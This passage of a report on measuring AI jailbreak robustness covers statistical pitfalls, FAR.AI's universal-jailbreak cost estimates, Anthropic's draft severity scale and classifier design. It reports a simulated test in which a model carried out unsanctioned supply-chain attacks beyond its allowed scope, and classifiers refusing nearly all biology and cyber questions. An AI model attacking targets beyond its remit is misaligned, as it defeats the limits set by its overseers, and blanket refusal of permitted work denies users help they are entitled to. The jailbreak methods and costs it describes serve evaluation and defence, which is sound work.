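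The correction works only if the error rates fit the system under test. With each system's own error rates, it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.6 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 for B, both equal to the true rate of 0.5. If the testers instead pooled their labelled responses and used the average error rates (TPR 0.83, FPR 0.23) for both systems, the corrected rates would be 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. The false gap would grow from 14 percentage points to 23, and readers might trust it more because of the correction.

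*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers justify any calibration they share between models. It also recommends reporting the difference between the judge's TPR and FPR, which measures how well the judge separates successes from failures, and how much this difference varies between models. A small difference makes the corrected rate unstable because the formula divides by it. Large variation is a warning against shared calibration, but pooling can fail even without variation, as it does for A and B, which both have a difference of 0.6.

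### Small samples and small settings

The errors described so far are systematic, so a larger test would not remove them. Small tests also have sampling error. Most public datasets of harmful requests have between 100 and 500 entries. Researchers often use only part of a dataset, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 requests, and don't always explain how they chose them. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

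If the companies with 3% and 6% had each tested 100 requests, the same calculation would give intervals of roughly 0.6% to 8.5% and 2.2% to 12.6%. A difference of at least three percentage points would arise by chance about three times in ten between equally secure systems. Each company would need to test about 370 requests for the difference between those rates to be statistically significant by the usual standard. When both systems face the same requests, comparing the results request by request can often detect smaller differences, so the individual results are worth keeping.

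Attack success rates also vary with technical details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on the same 100 requests and the same Llama 3.1 model, changing only details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system prompt. In another test, mishandling a single invisible space at the start of the model's reply reduced the rate from 91% to 63%. A competent researcher might have chosen any of these set-ups or made the same mistakes, so two laboratories could report quite different rates for the same attack on the same model.

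Beyer and colleagues also compared two popular judges on more than five million responses. The gap between the judges varied by attack and by model, reaching about 25 percentage points in some cases, so the choice of judge could change rankings in a way that a constant gap would not. People had not labelled the responses, so the study does not show which judge was more accurate in each case, only that at least one was wrong where they disagreed.

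### What the two papers recommend

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they want to measure before they start, choose estimands that support the comparison they hope to make, and check that complying with each request would be a violation. Testers should also report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method, and correct for those errors where they differ.

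Beyer and colleagues concentrate on noise. They ask for:

- larger and better datasets, used whole where possible;
- careful documentation of technical settings;
- attacks compared at equal effort or equal success;
- refusals of harmless requests reported alongside resistance to attacks;
- several judges, with people checking perhaps 100 responses for each new attack or defence;
- several responses sampled per request, under the settings that real users would encounter.

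The lists mostly complement each other, but they differ on what standardisation can achieve. Beyer and colleagues hope that shared datasets and settings will make results easy to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues, responding to similar proposals, argue that an identical set-up is not enough because the judge may still treat two systems differently. Systems A and B support this argument. Standardisation would remove the variation due to templates and precision, but someone would still have to check the judge's verdicts against people's.

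Nguyen and colleagues also suggest giving the plain request as many attempts as the jailbreak, which is an easy safeguard against misleading counts. They recommend keeping every response and verdict, because nobody can recount a result under a different rule without those records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for that reason.

### The case for tolerating noisy rates

Beyer and colleagues set out the case against their own position. Attacks can take hundreds of thousands of computations per request, so insisting on large datasets would slow research and shut out university groups. Small tests are often enough when an effect is large, and one influential attack paper supported its claims with 50 requests. Researchers have also found 100 questions that closely reproduce models' scores on a general knowledge test of more than 15,000. Judges are imperfect but improving,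 and image generation advanced rapidly despite widely criticised metrics.

This argument is persuasive for research that looks for promising ideas. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests, the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%, and noise could not plausibly make a secure system look that weak. The argument is much weaker for a buyer choosing between systems with attack success rates of 3% and 6%, or for [the public rankings of current models] that a later section discusses, where the differences are often small. The 100 questions also worked because researchers could check them against the full test, whereas nobody has a complete set of attackers' goals to check a short list of harmful requests against.

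### Red teaming that does not measure

A more basic reply is that red teaming need not measure anything, because one working attack is enough to reveal a weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and describe such work as a kind of existence proof that can also reveal problems nobody had thought to look for. They limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates others might compare.

If the shop's testers found 12 weaknesses last year and seven this year, the assistant has not necessarily become more secure. The testers may have had less time this year, or chosen harder targets after the easy ones were fixed. A manager who concludes from these counts that security has improved needs the same support as for a comparison of percentages.

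Existence proofs also depend on a sound definition of success. One false positive hardly changes a rate based on 1,000 requests, but if the testers report a single jailbreak and the response only translated the request back into English, they have not shown that the attack works.

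## Attacker effort and the severity of a successful attack

A genuine jailbreak may matter little if it takes a month to find, or if it yields only information that the attacker could get from a search engine. A success rate doesn't measure this effort or severity. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two models are asked for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores both at 100%, although the second model took ten times as much effort to break.

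Practitioners in older branches of security measure a system's work factor, which is the amount of computing an attacker must do to break it. Defenders try to make an attack take more work than the people likely to try it would put in. The same idea helps in choosing K, the number of attempts in an any-of-K success rate, which should reflect how many attempts the likely attacker would make. A customer who types messages to the online shop's assistant by hand may give up after ten, but one who writes a script can send thousands.

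### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of breaking four leading models. They used the 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known techniques mentioned earlier, and 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains.

Testing every combination on every request and model would have taken about 2.2 million tests, so they worked in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12. In the last stage, a combination had to succeed on at least 54 of all 72 requests, which is the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The first stage still took 240,000 tests. It probably discarded few universal jailbreaks, because an attack that the automated judges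 would score at 75% has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No finds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No finds |

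These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. The gap between Grok and Gemini under random search is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for their rates do not overlap (about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini).

The expert's advantage is larger than it appears from the counts, because the expert had half as many combinations. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone drawing at random would need about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini, while the expert would need one or two for either model. The expert did better mainly by favouring techniques with a good record and leaving out weak ones.

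Repeating a request was sometimes enough to get a harmful answer without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also sent each plain request to each model ten times. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

### Turning the counts into dollars

Each cost in the table is the total spent on random search against a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These costs imply totals of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's cost per jailbreak is higher both because the search found fewer jailbreaks and because it cost more to run. The higher running cost has little to do with security, since a developer could double the cost of jailbreaking its model simply by doubling its prices.

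FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates what $58 bought. It describes an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested", but the $58 figure is for attacks that are universal in at least one domain, and no combination was universal in biology against Grok 4.5.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. An appendix by Timm and colleagues therefore estimates the cost to an attacker who tries candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests and confirms the survivors on more. Confirmation takes 103 tests. That is the smallest number that would wrongly accept an attack with a 75% success rate only 5% of the time, while correctly accepting one with an 85% success rate 80% of the time. If a share s of candidates pass the screen, the attacker makes 8 + 95s attempts per candidate on average. The estimated cost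 is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor.

The last term, the redundancy factor, corrects for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two candidates by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number of different techniques they use in total, ignoring any technique that every candidate uses. For ten equally effective jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have no techniques in common and 10 if they all use exactly the same ones. A factor of 10 multiplies the estimated cost by ten, because Timm and colleagues treat the ten jailbreaks as a single weakness.

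That reasoning is sound for a developer, who may be able to fix all ten at once. It fits the appendix's attacker less well, because someone who draws candidates from a pool at random will find one of ten near-copies just as quickly as one of ten unrelated attacks. The correction therefore probably makes the models look harder for that attacker to break than they are.

With the correction, the estimates for Grok 4.5 run from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro run from $307 to $581 for the same two domains. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology. Timm and colleagues correctly say that the choice of method does not change the ranking of the models, but it does change the ranking of domains. Cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest domain by average spending, at $24 per find, but by the appendix's estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains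 in which Grok failed. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been variants of a few ideas, which the redundancy factor would penalise.

Timm and colleagues also varied the settings of their estimate one at a time:

- Without the screen, the median estimate across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- Depending on how fine a difference the attacker wants to detect, confirmation takes between 21 and 441 tests, and the cost changes roughly in proportion.
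- Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak lowers the estimate, partly because a higher success rate takes fewer tests to confirm.

The last result seems backwards, since a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. The explanation is that much of the estimated price is the cost of checking that an attack is reliable, which an attacker could skip. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break at every setting, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

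The amounts cover the fees for using the models, but not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the expert's time. FAR.AI says in its announcement that the amounts measure how hard an attack is to find with its tools and are not a market price.

### What zero finds in 1,000 tries supports

The effort per find cannot be calculated for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because there were no finds. As calculated earlier, zero finds in 1,000 random tries means, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after n tries with no successes is about 3/n.

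The bound applies only to random draws from FAR.AI's 67 techniques, against the models as they were in one week of July. It also applies to the pool as a whole, and the bound for any single strategy is looser. Timm and colleagues spread the random combinations evenly over 23 core strategies, which are the techniques that carry the harmful request, so each strategy had only about 43 tries. Zero finds in 43 tries gives an upper bound of about 7%. One strategy could therefore produce finds at a rate well above the overall bound, and an attacker who suspected this could concentrate on it.

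The judges missed some successes, which narrows the claim further. At their overall error rate, an attack that actually worked on 80% of requests would score about 61% and would not count. The search was therefore better at ruling out attacks that almost always work than those that work most of the time.

No such formula applies to the expert's 500 failures, because the expert did not choose the combinations at random. The failures may still be the better evidence. Most of the same combinations worked against Grok 4.5 but all of them failed against two other models, so those two are much more resistant to that expert's methods. However, the expert did not tailor the combinations to any model, and someone who studied Claude Fable 5 in particular might do better.

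Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they also estimate a cost, by replacing the zero successes in their cost formula with 3, the figure from the rule of three. This gives $14,200. They write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

This is too strong, because the formula gives the average effort and some attackers will succeed with less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, a random search would need about 333 tries on average but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

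The $14,200 figure is also better read as a label for "nothing found" than as a specific cost. The formula uses each model's own price per attempt, yet the result is the same for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It is also the same whether or not the attacker screens candidates first. If almost nothing passes the screen, skipping it should make the search about 13 times as expensive, because each candidate then takes 103 tests instead of eight. Some further assumption must be keeping the figure constant. The claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" between models depends on this figure.

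### Measuring effort in hours

The time a skilled team takes to break a model includes the human work that FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out. Davies, whose team at UK AISI attacks models for several leading developers, gave three comparisons in his talk:

| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different requests | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests |
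| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes for the earlier model | More than 7 hours for the later model |
| Latest models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The team had broken every model it tried, so reporting only whether an attack succeeded would have hidden all three differences. Davies credits the improvements mainly to targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, and much less to models becoming more capable. The talk's examples include GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which came out in 2025, so the hours can't be used to estimate how long current models would take to break.

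Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". In the second row, the earlier model took ten minutes to break because the team already knew a public attack that worked on it, while the seven hours for the later model include the time to invent an attack. If that attack became public, the next person might need only ten minutes for the later model too. Teams also get faster with practice, so a defence as strong as last year's could appear weaker. Each figure also seems to come from a single team breaking each model once, so there is no way to tell how much luck was involved.

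### Measuring effort in computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by counting the arithmetic operations an attack requires. A model with N parameters (the numbers it learned in training) needs about 2N operations for each token it processes, so producing a 250-token reply from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion operations. The count can also include the operations used by a second model that writes attacks and by any search through candidate texts, so different kinds of attack can be compared on one scale.

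For each attack and model, the researchers plot a "risk-compute curve", which shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations used per request. The curve is more useful than a single success rate because a reader can look up the risk at a chosen compute budget. One summary of the curve is the amount of computation at which the attack succeeds on half of the requests.

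The study tested ten small open models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, using three attacks: ready-made templates, a second model that rewrites the request, and the automated search GCG. Each attack was limited to ten steps. All three succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against an early version of Tulu 3 that had no safety training. These success rates don't show how much computation each attack needed. To reach 50% success, the templates needed 9 trillion operations and GCG needed 59 trillion, more than six times as many.

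More training did not always make Tulu 3 more resistant to attack. After the first stage of further training, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten steps, which took 52 trillion operations. After the last stage, they succeeded on 90% and needed only 26 trillion operations to reach 50%. Within a single model, the number of operations also varied up to fivefold between categories of harm, much as Davies found with hours.

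Ehghaghi and colleagues report that safety training by reinforcement learning raised the overall compute needed to attack another model, Qwen3-4B. The compute needed rose for the templates and the rewriting attack but fell for GCG. Within ten steps, GCG never reached a 50% success rate against the original model, but it reached that rate against the safety-trained version at 189 trillion operations. Its success rate rose from 36% to 67%. An attacker who can choose between methods cares about the one that works with the least compute, so an average across attacks can hide the change that matters most.

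Operation counts have a serious drawback for comparing models. A larger model uses more operations for every reply, so it looks harder to break even if an attack succeeds after the same number of attempts. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from each step requiring more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that operations convert into dollars or energy by a fixed factor, so the choice of unit doesn't change the rankings. This is true when everything runs on the same hardware, but not across hosted models, whose developers do the computing and charge different prices for it.

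Measuring computation also leaves out human work. The templates look as if they take little effort because somebody else had already invented them. Operation counts and Davies's hours complement each other, since the first measures the work of machines and the second the work of experts. Neither includes the attacker's risk of losing an account or attracting the police, which may deter some attackers more than the work involved.

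All these measures mix the effort of finding an attack with the effort of using it. An expert may take days to find a universal jailbreak, but anybody who receives a copy can use it by sending a few messages. Defenders therefore need to know both how much effort the first attacker needed and how easily the next one could get the same result.

### When a successful attack gives the attacker little

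Severity is how much harm a successful attack makes possible. A yes-or-no verdict is a poor guide to severity, as a dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on the model three days after its release, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

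Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. The company concluded that this was a minor jailbreak that gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the output as apparently useful for conducting cyberattacks. Both descriptions could be right, because information can be useful to an attacker and still be easy to get elsewhere. The two sides had no shared scale for deciding how much that availability should count. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

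### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Soon after the model's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with industry partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at an expert's level, or a large speed-up for experts | Nothing beyond what existing tools provide |
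| Breadth | One technique that works for many targets and kinds of attack | A technique that works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | A technique that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret |

The first two axes describe what the attacker gains, and the last two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a problem in the real world. Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models. If a jailbroken model produces many candidate exploits but only an expert can tell which ones work, the jailbreak scores lower on capability gain, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

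The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix it soon, or if it is more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

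Much of the effort discussed above fits into this scale. The cost of FAR.AI's search relates to discoverability, the number of attempts per request relates to ease of weaponization, and the 75% threshold measures breadth. The scale also includes capability gain, which Timm and colleagues did not assess. They cite earlier work in which jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, and newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable. If so, Grok 4.5's cyber jailbreaks could be highly severe, but without a score for capability gain, nobody can rule out CJS-0. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it does not apply to Grok 4.5's chemical and nuclear jailbreaks.

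### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers could already do, so the same jailbreak can have different scores at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today the gain would be zero and the rating would fall to CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technique can also count as severe under the draft if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task takes.

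This is a sensible way to measure the additional harm from one jailbreak. A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know whether the restriction would deprive attackers of anything. A severity rating made this way needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, since it can go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

Developers could also use a moving baseline to excuse a general decline in safeguards. Anthropic's June outline includes weaker AI models among the existing tools. If several developers release models with poor safeguards, each can argue that its own jailbreaks add little to what the other models already allow. Those ratings might all be correct even though attackers have gained a capability they lacked a year earlier. A scale for individual jailbreaks can't measure that change, so somebody has to track the baseline separately.

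### Developers who set their own scope

A developer has a stake in how serious its own jailbreaks appear. Anthropic drafted its scale just after losing access to its market over a jailbreak that it considered minor, and its defence rested on the axis where a score of zero ends the scoring. The company also decides what its safeguards should prevent. Its cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without a cybersecurity element, and it doesn't try to stop users from extracting the system prompt, which it publishes anyway. That is reasonable for Anthropic, but the online shop considers its assistant's system prompt confidential and would want to know if an attacker could extract it.

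Anthropic keeps similar control over rewards for outside researchers. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information, "based on our sole criteria and discretion". Gleave leads FAR.AI, which has unusually good access to developers, and reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on any given report.

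*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the situation to software vendors maintaining their own system for rating vulnerabilities. Its author would prefer an organisation such as OWASP to manage jailbreak scoring, and acknowledges a bias as a founding member of OWASP's project to develop a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

These are good reasons to want independent scoring, but they don't show that the four axes are wrong. Publishing the rubric lets outsiders challenge it. Anthropic's central claim about the Amazon report was that weaker models could do the same things, and anyone with the report and access to those models could check that. The ban on lowering a calculated level also limits a developer's discretion, although the developer can still influence the four scores behind it.

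Control of severity scales has since begun to extend beyond individual companies. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed a rating system based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A shared system would make it harder for a single company to adjust the scale to suit itself, but the companies would still, as a group, be rating their own products.

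### Trade-offs inside a single score

Adding up scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. Suppose one scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 0 on the other two axes. It gives expert-level help with a few tasks, but it is hard to use and only a trusted researcher knows about it. Another scores 1, 1, 1 and 2, which also totals 5, but it gives slight help to anyone who looks it up online.

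The developer should treat the two attacks differently. The first should be kept secret and repaired carefully, because a leak would quickly make it easier to find. The second is already circulating, so secrecy would not help, but it does little harm. The single level omits the information the developer needs to choose the right response.

There is a mathematical case for adding. Expected harm is closer to a product than a sum, since a jailbreak that does a lot of damage but that nobody can obtain causes little harm. If g, b, w and d stand for the actual sizes of the four factors, and harm is proportional to their product, then

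log(harm) = log g + log b + log w + log d + a constant.

Adding the scores is therefore correct if each extra point on every axis multiplies the harm by the same amount. Anthropic describes the final levels as logarithmic in spirit, but the points on the axes stand for verbal descriptions, and going from 1 to 2 on breadth may not multiply the harm as much as the same step on discoverability. The rule about zero capability gain handles the one case where the sum would be plainly absurd. In other cases, publishing the four scores beside the level would take no extra work and would let readers weigh them for themselves.

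In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and many organisations came to use that number alone to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research in which this worked no better than choosing flaws at random. Attackers may never exploit a severe flaw, or may be unable to reach the machine that has it. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision framework, and other systems estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. Anthropic's draft has no equivalent estimate. Discoverability comes closest, but it describes whether attackers could obtain a technique, not whether they would want to use it.

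The draft also leaves out the system around the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. A technique rated CJS-1 could be a disaster for the company running the agent, while a CJS-3 technique for writing exploits might do an online shop that runs the chatbot no direct harm beyond an unexpected bill.

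## The deployed configuration: safeguards, access and change over time

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small group of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Any claim about how secure such a model is therefore needs to name the configuration.

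### Five routes to a model

| Route | What protects the model | What a test of this route can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The developer's system prompt, filters and account rules | How the model behaves under other system prompts |
| Developer interface | The developer's filters, and any system prompt the customer writes | The filters and tools that the customer adds |
| Trusted-access tier | Vetting of users, with looser filters | What an unvetted user could obtain |
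| Third-party platform | Some mix of the developer's safeguards and the platform's own | Differences between platforms |
| Downloaded weights | The model's training, which the user can alter | Little, if the testers may alter the model too |

Anthropic's products show how these routes can differ. When the company tested Mythos 5.1 in its consumer app, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A developer who uses the same model directly, with a different system prompt, may not get that benefit. On most interfaces, though apparently not all, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag, so Fable 5.1's security also depends on the older model's safeguards.

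The trusted tier has variants too. One programme relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted life scientists, and Anthropic planned to relax the cyber safeguards through another. Any enterprise customer can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Vetting changes who the likely attackers are, so a test for this tier should give more weight to stolen accounts and dishonest insiders than to anonymous members of the public.

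Downloaded weights are the extreme case. A good score for a hosted model is almost no evidence that a downloaded copy is secure, because whoever runs the copy can leave out the filters and, as Timm and colleagues point out, interfere directly with how the model produces text.

### Testing with the filters on and off

Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's model would attack targets outside the limits of a simulated cybersecurity exercise. AISI disabled the model's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt without them. The result is therefore evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the classifiers would have blocked that behaviour. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2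 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that results with safeguards disabled do not reflect performance in public deployment.

Results without filters are most relevant to judging what trusted users or thieves who steal the weights could do, and how bad a failure of the filters would be. Anthropic reports cyber results of this kind for Mythos 5.1 but not for Fable 5.1. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against the JavaScript engine of an outdated Firefox. The trials left out the browser's usual outer defences. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently throughout the capability tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that the two models perform almost identically on cyber tasks.

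That conclusion holds for users who don't try to evade the classifiers. An attacker who gets past them reaches the same weights that produced the 245 exploits. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the classifiers recognise undisguised requests and, separately, whether they withstand attempts to fool them.

The launch figures for Fable 5 include both kinds of test. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in an internal evaluation the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but the evaluation included no attempts to evade them. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. The partner's result is better evidence of resistance to attack, though it covers only known techniques and single messages. The internal test also blocked flagged requests outright, so it did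 not measure the help a user might get from the fallback model.

### How Fable 5's cyber classifiers sort requests

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and intervene when they detect a prohibited use. In Fable 5.1 they work in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Most traffic therefore skips the slower second check, but the language model never examines an attack that the probe misses.

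Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories according to how much they would help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
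| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this precautionary blocking the safety margin. The company can adjust the margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

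Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unblocks requests inside the margin, and is most concerned about universal jailbreaks. This distinction is reasonable, and the company's defence in the Amazon dispute relies on it. But it also means that a test made up of low-risk requests could produce a high attack success rate against Fable 5 without eliciting anything Anthropic set out to prevent.

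The cyber classifiers do not cover some topics, including fraud, system prompt extraction, cheating in games, solving captchas, automating purchases and stealing cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. An online shop worried mainly about bots buying up its stock would learn nothing about that threat from a perfect score on Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

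### Missed attacks and false refusals

A simplified model shows what adjusting the margin does. Suppose that a classifier gives every request a risk score and blocks those that score t or higher. It can make two kinds of error:

miss rate = Pr(score < t, given that the request is harmful)

false-refusal rate = Pr(score ≥ t, given that the request is harmless)

Widening the margin means lowering the threshold t. The classifier then misses fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones, even though it is no better at telling them apart. If t is low enough, it blocks everything. A developer who reports only missed attacks could therefore present a lower threshold as a technical advance.

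Fable 5 came fairly close to that limit in two domains. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. This refusal rate affects how to interpret FAR.AI's tests, which found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. The safeguards still had to recognise disguised requests, which is an achievement, but they did not have to distinguish them from ordinary biology questions with much precision.

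False-refusal rates depend on the mix of requests, just as attack success rates do. Artificial Analysis, which ran a broader set of tasks, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on only about 8% of them, mostly science questions. A hospital and a law firm could therefore see very different rates from the same product. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its score, while Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

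The classifier Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but does not say how much more often.

A high false-refusal rate matters even to a regulator concerned only with missed weapons-related attacks, because it suggests that the current settings may not last. Frustrated customers give the developer a strong reason to loosen them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a change. The company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and in August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier lets through nothing harmful that the old one stopped, then roughly 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were for requests that the company is now willing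 to let Fable 5 answer.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. Refusals could have fallen because the classifier improved, without missing more attacks, or because its threshold was raised, which would miss more. The 85% figure is compatible with either explanation or a mix of both. Publishing the false-positive and miss rates on the same requests, before and after the change, would show which is right.

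### Which defence stopped the attack

A system's good overall figures may depend on a defence that its owner is about to remove. In a June 2026 study, Maiorano used the 17 probes described earlier to try to attribute results to particular defences. The targets were stubs, small programs that imitate a chatbot's responses without a live language model. One had no defences, one had only a filter for suspicious phrases, and one had only usage limits. The fourth had both, along with a login for its tools and a scrubber that removed confidential details from text. The table gives the number of vulnerable responses the probes found.

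| OWASP risk | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The phrase filter dealt with jailbreaks and leaked system prompts but did nothing about the other three risks. Only the server with the full set of defences dealt with excessive agency, because only it required a login for its tools. A company that installed only the filter would still be exposed to most of the categories tested, even if it announced that it had covered OWASP's list.

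The column for usage limits is less trustworthy. That server had no defence against jailbreaks, but the probes found none because they arrived so quickly that the request limit cut them off. The same happened with the probes for leaks of sensitive information. In a separate test with a larger set of attacks, the server blocked 98–100% of them when they arrived in a burst and none when Maiorano kept the pace below five requests a second.

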